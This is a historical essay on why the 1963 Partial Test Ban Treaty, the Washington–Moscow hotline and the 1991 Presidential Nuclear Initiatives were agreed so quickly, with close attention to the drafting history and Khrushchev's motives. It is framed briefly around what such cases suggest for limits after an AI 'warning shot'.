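# Arms control agreed quickly after a crisis: the 1963 test ban, the hotline, the 1991 nuclear withdrawals and the prospects for AI

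## What was agreed after the shocks of 1962 and 1991, and how fast?

Arms control is the effort by states to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy, whether by treaty or by matching one another's restraint. It is usually slow. In *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, President George H. W. Bush (1991) described START, the treaty he had just signed to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, as the product of "almost a decade's work". A few agreements came much faster, in the weeks or months after a shock. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up an emergency communications link between Washington and Moscow, and three governments finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in eleven days of talks in July 1963. In 1991, within seven weeks of a failed coup in Moscow, the American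 and Soviet presidents each pledged, without signing an agreement, to withdraw or destroy whole classes of nuclear weapons.

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, striking event that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda. Writers on AI use "warning shot" for an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Whether a warning shot from AI could bring governments to a binding limit as quickly as they reached the agreements of 1963 and 1991 depends partly on what made those agreements quick.

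### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to put nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American invasion. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites under construction. All the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. President John F. Kennedy instead chose to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. He announced this on television on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. As work on the missile sites continued, American forces moved to DEFCON 2, the alert level that meant war involving the country's nuclear bombers and missiles was imminent.

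On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he sent a second message demanding that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy answered only the first letter, but his brother Robert, the attorney general, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would leave Turkey soon anyway. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles. The National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* puts the length of the crisis at thirteen days, from 16 to 28 October.

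Kennedy and Khrushchev were already writing to each other about arms control as the Cuban missile crisis ended. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev told Kennedy that he wanted to continue their exchange on banning nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that perhaps now they could "make real progress in this vital field".

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

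Most American sources call the treaty the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Its first article, as reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, forbids any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground tests remain legal if no radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the treaty, and any other state may join.

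Fallout had made testing a public issue. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958, and one American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The three governments had set out to negotiate a comprehensive ban that also covered underground explosions, but they could not agree on how to check it. A state could detect most explosions in the atmosphere, under water or in space from outside the other side's territory, using its own air samplers, seismometers and, later, satellites, which are known in arms control as national technical means. Underground explosions were harder to identify because their tremors can resemble those of earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors would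 visit the place where a suspicious event had occurred. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspection.

Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO, the American-led alliance, and the Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led counterpart, but he settled for the test ban without it.

### The hotline

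The second agreement of 1963, reached a few weeks before the treaty, was much smaller. It set up a direct emergency link between the two capitals. During the missile crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive; the new link cut that to minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020). It carried only text, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. Teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin were connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. The two governments preferred text because it gave each leader time to read a message carefully before answering.

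On the day the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". It let the two governments communicate faster but did not limit any weapon, so it counts as arms control only in a broad sense. It is therefore weaker evidence than the test ban that a shock can produce limits.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 18 August 1991 hardline officials detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday residence in Crimea, and the next day they announced that they had taken over the government. The coup had collapsed by 21 August. Unlike the missile crisis, it was not a confrontation between the superpowers, and Bush told Americans the following month that he did not believe their country had been at greater risk of nuclear attack during the coup. People had asked him whether Soviet nuclear weapons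 were under adequate control, and he proposed talks with Moscow about keeping them safe. But he mainly argued that there was an opportunity to act. He said that the Soviet threat to Western Europe had faded, that new leaders in Moscow were questioning their huge arsenal, and that the events of August "not only permit, but indeed demand swifter, bolder action".

The action Bush announced on 27 September dealt mainly with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield or at sea and usually have a shorter range than the weapons each side aims at the other's homeland. Bush said the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships, and he called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered with pledges of his own on 5 October. Bush added further measures on 28 January 1992,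 and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, followed a day later. Together, these pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest numerical cut ever in so short a time. That period begins before the pledges, so they may not account for all of the fall. Still, the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes their combined effect as "real disarmament at lightning speed".

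### Three legal forms

The three agreements bound governments in different ways, and the form affected how long each took.

Signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty settled its text but did not put it into force. All three original parties first had to ratify it, each through its own constitutional procedure, and deposit the documents to prove it. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. The treaty came into force on 10 October, sixty-six days after signature. Ratification gives states a commitment that is permanent, or close to it. The treaty has no end date, and a party may withdraw only if it judges that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must also give three months' notice.

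The hotline was established by a memorandum of understanding, which took effect as soon as two diplomats signed it, without a vote in any legislature. It was still a binding international agreement. The State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding, with annex* (1963) is number 5362 in the government's official series of treaties and other international acts, which also includes the Partial Test Ban Treaty as number 5433. This simple form suited an agreement about cables and teleprinters that required neither military to give anything up.

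The 1991 withdrawals were what arms controllers call reciprocal unilateral measures, in which one state announces steps on its own and invites the other to match them. There was no legal agreement. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, recommend the approach for times when formal talks are blocked, because a president can take such steps without a vote in parliament. The weakness is that a president can also reverse them. Neither side had to give notice, and neither had a right to inspect the other. The pledges survived the dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991, less than three months after Gorbachev had made his, because the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus each promised to honour them. Bush (1992) gave them credit for this in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*.

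### How fast is fast?

Any claim about the speed of these agreements depends on where the counting starts. The table gives the main dates.

| Case | First serious proposal | Shock | Final talks open | Agreement | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Geneva talks from 31 October 1958 (first Soviet proposal May 1955) | Cuban Missile Crisis, 16–28 October 1962 | 15 July 1963, Moscow | Initialled 25 July 1963, signed 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
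| Hotline | 18 April 1962, in an American draft disarmament treaty | Cuban Missile Crisis, 16–28 October 1962 | 9 April 1963, Geneva | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 (first test message 30 August) |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Gorbachev's proposals, some years earlier | Failed coup in Moscow, 18–21 August 1991 | None | Pledges of 27 September and 5 October 1991, extended 28–29 January 1992 | None (American withdrawals complete by 2 July 1992) |

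The test ban best shows how the time taken depends on where one starts counting. The final talks took eleven days, counting both 15 and 25 July, though other accounts say ten or twelve. The finished text came nine months after the end of the missile crisis and nearly five years after the Geneva talks opened. The usual statement that the treaty took eight years counts from May 1955, when the Soviet Union first proposed a test ban. But that offer was part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, which Washington could not accept. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) classes it with the proposals of the early 1950s that each side made mainly for propaganda. The autumn of 1958 is a better starting point, because the three governments then began negotiating a ban and suspended their own tests while they did so.

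How long the hotline took to agree also depends on which proposal one counts as the first. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954. According to the State Department narrative in the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States first proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, six months before the crisis. The Soviet Union accepted in principle only in April 1963, and direct talks opened a few days later, on 9 April, as the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest* reported at the time. The two sides signed the agreement fourteen months after the American proposal.

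The hotline was agreed faster than the test ban, whether one counts from the first proposal or from the crisis, when the gap was about five weeks. Yet its final talks lasted ten weeks, against eleven days for the test ban, a treaty that restricted the weapons programmes of three nuclear powers. The likely main reason is that the hotline talks had more work left to do. Once both governments had accepted the idea of a hotline, they still had to settle the engineering, and as late as 8 June the State Department was describing the talks as "technical discussions", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Accord Near On Hot Line*. The test ban's technical arguments had taken place in Geneva years before.

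The 1991 pledges came quickly by almost any measure. Bush spoke thirty-seven days after the coup collapsed, and Gorbachev replied eight days later. Even here, the ideas predated the coup. NATO had said in 1990 that it would propose that both sides remove their nuclear artillery shells from Europe, and the National Security Archive finds that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

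Historians and officials have explained the speed of the 1963 treaty in two ways. The State Department narrative in the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* credits the "long years of discussion", which had narrowed the disagreements before the delegations met in Moscow. The JFK Library puts more weight on the crisis, after which both leaders understood how near they had come to war. Neither explanation alone fits the dates well. Washington and London had a draft of the limited treaty ready in August 1962, two months before the crisis, but Khrushchev did not accept it, so preparation was not enough. After the crisis he kept refusing a limited ban for another eight months, until 2 July 1963, which is a long delay if the shock alone changed his mind. It remains unclear whether the crisis brought about the treaty or only hastened one that was already mostly written.

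## How much of the test ban was drafted before the missile crisis?

Most of the treaty's substance was already in the draft for a limited ban that the United States and Britain presented in Geneva on 27 August 1962. Since 1959, each side had proposed versions of a ban that exempted underground tests, or just the smaller ones, but each time the other side refused or attached a condition that the proposing side would not accept.

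### The moratorium and the near-agreement of 1960

The Geneva talks ran alongside a pause in testing. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year on similar terms, and all three countries hurried through a last round of explosions before the talks opened at the end of October. The moratorium held for nearly three years, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA. No treaty required it and no inspectors checked it. Late in 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Khrushchev repeated that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did.

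The idea of exempting underground tests, the hardest to check, from the ban came up soon after the talks began. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower suggested starting with a ban on tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet government refused, and for several years it continued to refuse whenever the idea returned. James Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, gives one reason: Soviet leaders thought the Americans and British would have a technical advantage in underground testing. Goodby worked on the negotiations for the American government from 1961 to 1963 and helped write the limited draft, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

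*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, describes the phased treaty that the United States proposed in February 1960. The treaty would have banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space up to whatever height the parties could agree to monitor. Underground, it would have banned only explosions of seismic magnitude 4.75 or above, with about twenty on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, called this an invitation to renew the arms race, since smaller underground tests could continue. Five days later he formally declared it unacceptable because his government wanted a comprehensive treaty. But on 19 March he offered to accept the American threshold if all three powers also refrained from smaller underground tests while their scientists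 studied how to identify them.

According to Burr and Montford, the leaders still had to settle how many inspections each country would allow and how long the moratorium on small underground tests would last. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Soviet territory, and the summit collapsed. Goodby thinks the incident ended any remaining chance of a treaty under Eisenhower.

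It is hard to know how good that chance was. In February the Soviet delegation was still refusing to say how many inspections it would accept. That August it offered three a year, compared with the American figure of twenty, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. A successful summit might have produced a higher offer, but the two sides were far apart.

The agreement they were discussing in 1960 would also have looked very different from the treaty of 1963. The three governments had already agreed on a preamble, seventeen articles and an annex. The original Western plan for enforcing a ban called for 160 to 170 control posts with a staff of 61 at each, or about 10,000 people in all. That was more than twice as many as the United Nations Secretariat employed when Jacobson and Stein were writing. The complete treaty that the Western governments presented in April 1961 filled 75 pages,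 including the annex, in the version circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 June 1961 from the Permanent Representatives* (1961).

### Berlin and the end of the moratorium

The next superpower crisis made agreement harder. In 1961 Khrushchev was trying to push the United States, Britain and France out of West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany and had been under their occupation since the Second World War. He and Kennedy clashed at a summit in Vienna in June. In August the East German government, with Khrushchev's approval, built a wall between the two halves of the city, and Kennedy expanded American conventional and nuclear forces. On 30 August the Soviet news agency TASS announced the end of the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September.

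Two days later Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. They asked for no international inspectors and said each country's own instruments would be enough to check compliance with the ban, a concession no Western government had made since the Geneva talks began. The Soviet government would have had to abandon a test series it had just started, and it refused. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered American tests to resume underground, and the joint offer lapsed on 9 September. The Soviet series later included a bomb of more than fifty megatons, the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962.

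The moratorium ended for other reasons besides Berlin. The Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department had been urging Kennedy to resume testing since early in his presidency, and Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev was under similar pressure from his own military. According to the Office of the Historian, Tsarapkin later told the Geneva conference that the Soviet Union had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development. During the Berlin crisis in 1961, both governments thought war was possible but still gave up their only limit on testing, so fear of nuclear war does not reliably push leaders towards arms control.

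At the end of November the Soviet Union proposed an immediate ban in the three environments, checked only by national instruments. It cited the Western offer of 3 September as evidence that such instruments were good enough. Underground tests would stop under an uninspected moratorium until the powers had agreed on controls as part of general disarmament. The Soviet Union also wanted to bring France, which had tested its first bomb in February 1960, into the talks.

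Washington and London formally refused on 16 January 1962, insisting on international control. Arthur Dean, the American delegate, said the September offer was no precedent because it had covered only the atmosphere and had expired. Kennedy, however, had said during the autumn that he was still prepared to sign it. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the Western governments wanted, perhaps above all, to remain free to test in case the Soviet explosions had shifted the military balance. The conference broke up on 29 January after 353 meetings.

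Within three months, each side had proposed an atmospheric test ban that required no inspectors, and each had rejected the other's version. Their stated positions still differed on underground testing. The Soviet government would not sign a limited ban unless underground tests stopped as well, and after September 1961 the Americans would not rely on another moratorium they could not verify.

### The offices that wrote the drafts

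In Washington, the Committee of Principals, the heads of the agencies concerned with nuclear policy, had to approve American proposals. Not all of them were pressing for a test ban. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting after the moratorium had ended at which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented his department's case for preparing atmospheric tests. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, agreed with him. Jacobson and Stein point out that in practice any agency could block a position or hold out for its own, which made the process slow and left the negotiators with rigid instructions.

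Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 26 September 1961, at Kennedy's request and less than four weeks after the Soviet tests resumed. It was far smaller than the departments it had to deal with, but its director, William Foster, could advise the president directly. The agency took in most of the State Department's test ban supporters, who had years of experience negotiating with the Soviet Union, and recruited the scientists that the State Department lacked.

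Early in 1962 Goodby, by then on the agency's staff, became convinced that a comprehensive ban was probably out of reach and proposed writing two treaties. He recalled this in an interview published by ADST, which collects the oral histories of American diplomats, and said he had written most of the limited draft himself, with some help from Thomas Pickering, a junior foreign service officer. But in his later essay he says that Alan Neidle, from the agency's legal office, did most of the drafting.

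On 4 July Goodby passed a preliminary text to his contact at the British embassy, and the two governments worked through five drafts before the Defense Department received one. The British thought the Soviet Union would accept a limited ban only if it was very simple. They also argued that a limited ban could be negotiated only if the public and the Soviet government thought a comprehensive ban was feasible, so the two governments presented the limited draft as their second choice.

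The Committee of Principals discussed both treaties on 26 July, according to a list of documents published by the Office of the Historian. That summer it mostly discussed the inspection rules in the comprehensive draft, while the limited one "sailed through without much discussion", as Goodby puts it. The Joint Chiefs and the Atomic Energy Commission supported the limited ban, and the CIA thought the United States could monitor it. Officials may have approved it more easily because hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to agree, so they risked little by supporting it. In July 1963, when agreement was close, the Chiefs individually declared that a limited ban was not in the national interest.

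Goodby, a former member of the agency's staff, believes that without the agency the decisive steps would probably have slipped into a second Kennedy term. But he has an obvious interest in its reputation, and he says much the same about Macmillan's pressure on Kennedy. It is easier to show that the agency's work saved time, because when Khrushchev accepted a limited ban in July 1963, the Americans and British did not have to write one from scratch.

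### Two drafts on the table

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament took over as the main forum for the talks in March 1962. Its members included eight non-aligned countries. France was also a member but never took its seat. On 27 August, Dean and his British colleague, Joseph Godber, gave the committee two draft treaties and said their governments would sign either.

The comprehensive draft would have set up a fifteen-member international commission with its own staff, a network of detection stations and a yearly quota of on-site inspections. The limited draft was four pages long, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962).

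Dean defended both drafts the next day in a private session with the British and Soviet delegates. His speech is in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962). He said a limited ban would stop the increase in fallout and could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because no existing nuclear power had conducted its first test underground. He added that the ban needed no international machinery and "would not take long to negotiate and put into effect".

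Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, rejected both drafts at the same meeting. He said the West wanted the compulsory inspections in the comprehensive draft for military purposes. He argued that national instruments were enough, and that during the moratorium neither side had voiced any suspicion that the other was testing in secret. That was not quite true, since Jacobson and Stein note that the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* had accused the United States of secret testing in December 1959.

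Kuznetsov objected that the limited draft would legalise underground tests and speed up the arms race. He quoted Dean's statement of 17 August, which listed what even small underground explosions could achieve, including new tactical weapons. Godber replied that banning three kinds of test would not make the fourth any more legal than it already was. He compared this to finding husbands for three of four unmarried mothers, which did the fourth no harm while the search for the last father went on. Kuznetsov said the analogy was out of place.

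Both superpowers were testing in the atmosphere while their delegates argued. Dean complained of eight reported Soviet explosions in the current series, and the American series in the Pacific continued until 3 November. The Soviet delegation had rejected the limited draft outright, so nobody negotiated its wording until the following July.

### What changed between the draft and the treaty

When the three governments met in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviet side accepted the limited draft except for the clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and the withdrawal clause, according to the Office of the Historian.

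| Subject | Limited draft, August 1962 | Treaty, August 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon tests in the three environments | Banned | Banned (Article I) |
| Peaceful explosions in the three environments | Allowed if the parties agreed | Banned (Article I) |
| Underground tests | Allowed if no radioactive debris spreads beyond the state's borders | Same rule, with a statement that it does not prejudice a later comprehensive ban (Article I) |
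| International inspection | None | None |
| Withdrawal | Three listed grounds, after a request for a conference | "Extraordinary events", with three months' notice and no conference (Article IV) |

The 1963 treaty kept the 1962 draft's ban almost intact, along with its rule on debris and its lack of inspectors. The main addition to the ban's scope was the phrase "any other nuclear explosion", which removed the exception for peaceful uses. The Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use such explosions in a programme called Plowshare, and the 1962 draft would have allowed them even above ground if the other parties agreed.

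Article I also gained a sentence stating that the rule on underground tests was "without prejudice" to a future treaty banning all of them, according to the text reprinted by Salem Press. This partly answered Kuznetsov's complaint about legalising underground tests, but did not restrict them.

The negotiators rewrote the withdrawal clause more thoroughly. Under the draft, a party could leave if it believed that another party had broken the treaty, or if a nuclear test by an outside or unidentified state endangered its security. It first had to request a conference and, if one met, explain its reasons there. It could give notice only after the conference ended or sixty days after the request, whichever came first. Dean said the procedure would make any withdrawal "a most serious act". The final clause dropped the list of grounds and the conference.

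The remaining articles are mostly formal. Article II lets the parties amend the treaty by a majority that must include all three original members, and Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authoritative. Under Article III, all three governments receive signatures and ratifications, a job the 1962 comprehensive draft had given to a single state. Dean had also wanted a fixed cut-off date for testing in both treaties, but the final text has none, and the ban began when the treaty came into force.

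Goodby told ADST that the Soviet government had accepted his draft with "very minor changes". That is fair for the ban itself but understates how much the withdrawal clause was rewritten. It also leaves out a Soviet concession that comparing the two texts does not reveal. When the Soviet Union had previously offered a limited ban, it had also asked for a halt to underground tests. Khrushchev first dropped that condition on 2 July 1963.

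## Did the Cuban Missile Crisis cause the test ban?

The United States and Britain were offering a limited ban before the missile crisis, so the crisis cannot explain why they wanted one. It may help explain why Khrushchev proposed in July 1963 much the same ban that Kuznetsov had rejected ten months earlier, but those months also included a failed negotiation, a worsening quarrel with China and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy.

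### Khrushchev's offer and the talks of January 1963

Kennedy proposed giving priority to the problem of nuclear proliferation and to a test ban in his letter of 28 October, as the missile crisis ended, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange.

Khrushchev took this up on 19 December, in a letter about nuclear testing. He accepted two or three on-site inspections a year, although his government had refused all inspections since late 1961. An editors' note to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes his argument that ending nuclear tests was "a far simpler question" than Cuba, which the two governments had just settled. This is the best direct evidence that the crisis influenced him, though he was also asking for a concession and had reason to appeal to a danger both men had just escaped.

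The offer was for a comprehensive ban. Kennedy welcomed it but disputed the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed Arthur Dean had told Kuznetsov that the Americans would accept two to four a year, while Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. American and Soviet diplomats, later joined by the British, met ten times between 14 and 31 January to discuss this and other details. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise at the proposed sites. On the last day the Soviet side ended the talks and said it would continue in Geneva. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meetings, American officials thought this was a tactic to bring in pressure from other delegations and did not think the Soviet government had stopped wanting a treaty.

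Fear of war was probably not enough by itself to produce an agreement. The test ban talks failed in January 1963, only three months after the crisis, even though both leaders had said they wanted a ban and Khrushchev had accepted inspections in principle.

### Norman Cousins and the private letters

Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated partly through Norman Cousins, the editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review* and a founder of SANE, the country's best-known campaign against nuclear testing. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Before Cousins left, Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the American government wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way towards them. Cousins and Khrushchev talked alone for more than three hours that December, five days before Khrushchev sent his letter on inspections, according to Wittner's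 *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*.

The two sides then fell out over the number of inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, believing this would satisfy Kennedy, and he felt betrayed when it did not. In March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". Kennedy met Cousins for eighty minutes on 12 March and asked him to try again. In April Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev at his country retreat. By the end Khrushchev had agreed to treat the dispute as an honest misunderstanding, and he said the next move was up to Kennedy.

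Historians disagree about how much these visits mattered. Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, credits Cousins with making the thaw between the two leaders possible. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, uses new documents and secret White House recordings to argue that Cousins had only a small part in the larger effort, but that he stepped in at a pivotal moment and could talk directly to both men.

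The official letters fit the modest version better. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 16 March Macmillan sent Kennedy a thirteen-page letter urging him to revive the negotiations, perhaps by sending Khrushchev a personal message or an emissary to clear up the misunderstanding. Kennedy himself used the words "honest misunderstanding" on 11 April, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. So Cousins was giving Khrushchev in person an explanation that Kennedy was also sending through the Soviet ambassador, though Cousins may have made it easier to believe. But Wittner's account of what Khrushchev said to Cousins comes from Cousins's own memoir, which is not a disinterested source.

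Four days after his private message, Kennedy joined Macmillan in another letter, offering to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow to speak for them directly with Khrushchev. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), which contains the text, lists Goodby as its drafter. The two leaders were still seeking a comprehensive ban, with seven inspections a year.

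Few people in Washington expected much from the test ban talks. When the Committee of Principals met on 17 April 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said there was no evidence of Soviet flexibility. CIA director John McCone, whose account of the meeting the State Department published as *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), had the impression that Rusk thought a treaty was unobtainable. Rusk also called the last American test series mediocre and urged the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to plan the next one more energetically.

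Around the same time, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, told Rusk that Soviet leaders were in the middle of a reappraisal and were themselves divided over whether any agreement with the United States was possible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Soviet Ambassador*. By early June Khrushchev had accepted the proposal for talks in Moscow. *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, called his decision surprising and recalled that only a month earlier Kennedy had been talking about the genie being out of the bottle.

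### Two speeches

On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy said that total war made no sense in the nuclear age and asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced the Moscow talks and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. Cousins had suggested the speech and supplied a draft. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev later told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

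Wittner calls the speech the catalyst for the treaty. It may have been, but Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy gave it, and he praised it on 26 July, the day after the negotiators had initialled the text. The promise on testing was also less generous than it sounded. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a military staff officer's account of the preparations for Moscow, gives part of the reason for the promise: American officials believed the Soviet Union was about to start a new series of atmospheric tests, while the United States would not be ready for one until the summer of 1964.

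A better sign that the speech had some effect came about four days later, when Khrushchev told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that a partial ban might be possible. Spaak passed this on to the Americans and to NATO. However, Khrushchev could have made up his mind before the speech.

American officials were still pessimistic. At a meeting on 13 June they listed four subjects for the talks in Moscow, with a partial test ban third. Harriman said that if they expected the Soviet side to refuse an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as a propaganda exercise. Others doubted that a partial ban would do anything for its main purpose, which was to stop new countries from getting the bomb. The next day Rusk told the Committee of Principals that he had "no illusions" about the prospects. On 20 June David Ormsby-Gore, the British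 ambassador in Washington, questioned whether the Soviet government would stop insisting on a comprehensive ban or nothing.

Worse, the Soviet Union seemed to be testing again. *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21* reported a second suspicious event in the area of Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Kennedy thought it increasingly probable that Khrushchev had ordered small atmospheric tests, and he worried that the two governments would look foolish if they sent their envoys without mentioning it. The Americans were also keeping open the option of testing in the atmosphere themselves. On the morning of 21 June, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, spent nearly two hours discussing which weapons to explode there in 1964. He then went to the White House for a meeting with Kennedy on Harriman's mission, according to his *Office Diary* (Seaborg,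 1963). Eight months after the missile crisis, the people preparing for the talks did not see the two countries as being on a steady course towards a treaty.

Khrushchev made the offer publicly in East Berlin on 2 July. He accused the Western powers of obstructing a comprehensive ban and said his government was willing to sign a ban covering the three environments. He also called for the non-aggression pact, but did not make clear whether he would sign one without the other. According to the State Department memorandum, the partial ban got much more serious attention in Washington only after this. Burr and Montford note that even on 9 July Kennedy and his advisers were unsure that they could get it.

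### Why did Khrushchev change his mind?

Public anger over fallout helps explain why both sides found a limited ban attractive, since it would end most fallout without ending weapons development. When Khrushchev met the Western envoys on 15 July, he said a ban in the three environments would meet the demands of world opinion. But the anger predated the crisis. SANE had been campaigning since 1957, and public opinion had not stopped either superpower from testing in the atmosphere in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev's government also refused the draft of August 1962, although public anger was just as much a reason to accept it then.

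Kennedy was more worried about new nuclear states. In March 1963 he told reporters that there might be fifteen, twenty or twenty-five by the 1970s. A test ban was a rather weak remedy. In February, analysts at his own Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had concluded that even a comprehensive ban would not by itself be a significant obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons, although it would improve the chances of other measures. A limited ban would do less, because a country could still develop a bomb by testing underground, at greater expense. Kennedy had also been pressing the proliferation argument before the missile crisis, so it does little to explain why the Soviet position changed.

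Soviet leaders feared a nuclear-armed West Germany more than any other new nuclear state. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, trace Khrushchev's threats over Berlin and Cuba partly to this prospect. The United States was then promoting a multilateral force, a nuclear-armed NATO fleet that would include West Germans. Kennedy assured Khrushchev in April that no one could use it without American consent. This evidently did not satisfy Khrushchev, who replied on 30 April with arguments against putting nuclear weapons on the territory of NATO countries. The test ban would make it harder for West Germany to develop its own bomb if it signed, but would not restrict the multilateral force. On 21 June Kennedy asked about giving up the force, and Rusk advised against considering it because the allies were so deeply involved. Khrushchev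 made his East Berlin offer without having won the concession he wanted on West Germany.

The Soviet quarrel with China fits the dates better. Chinese leaders intended to build their own bomb and saw the test ban talks as directed against them. By June 1963 the Soviet and Chinese parties were about to hold a high-level meeting in Moscow, and Ormsby-Gore thought the chances of a test ban depended on how it went. The meeting was bitter. Deng Xiaoping, who led the Chinese side, attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues while Harriman was in the city. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Harriman's talks, he cabled Washington on 18 July that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty in order to isolate China. At a reception, the wife of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told the American ambassador that the treaty would be a way to call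 China to account when it tested its first bomb.

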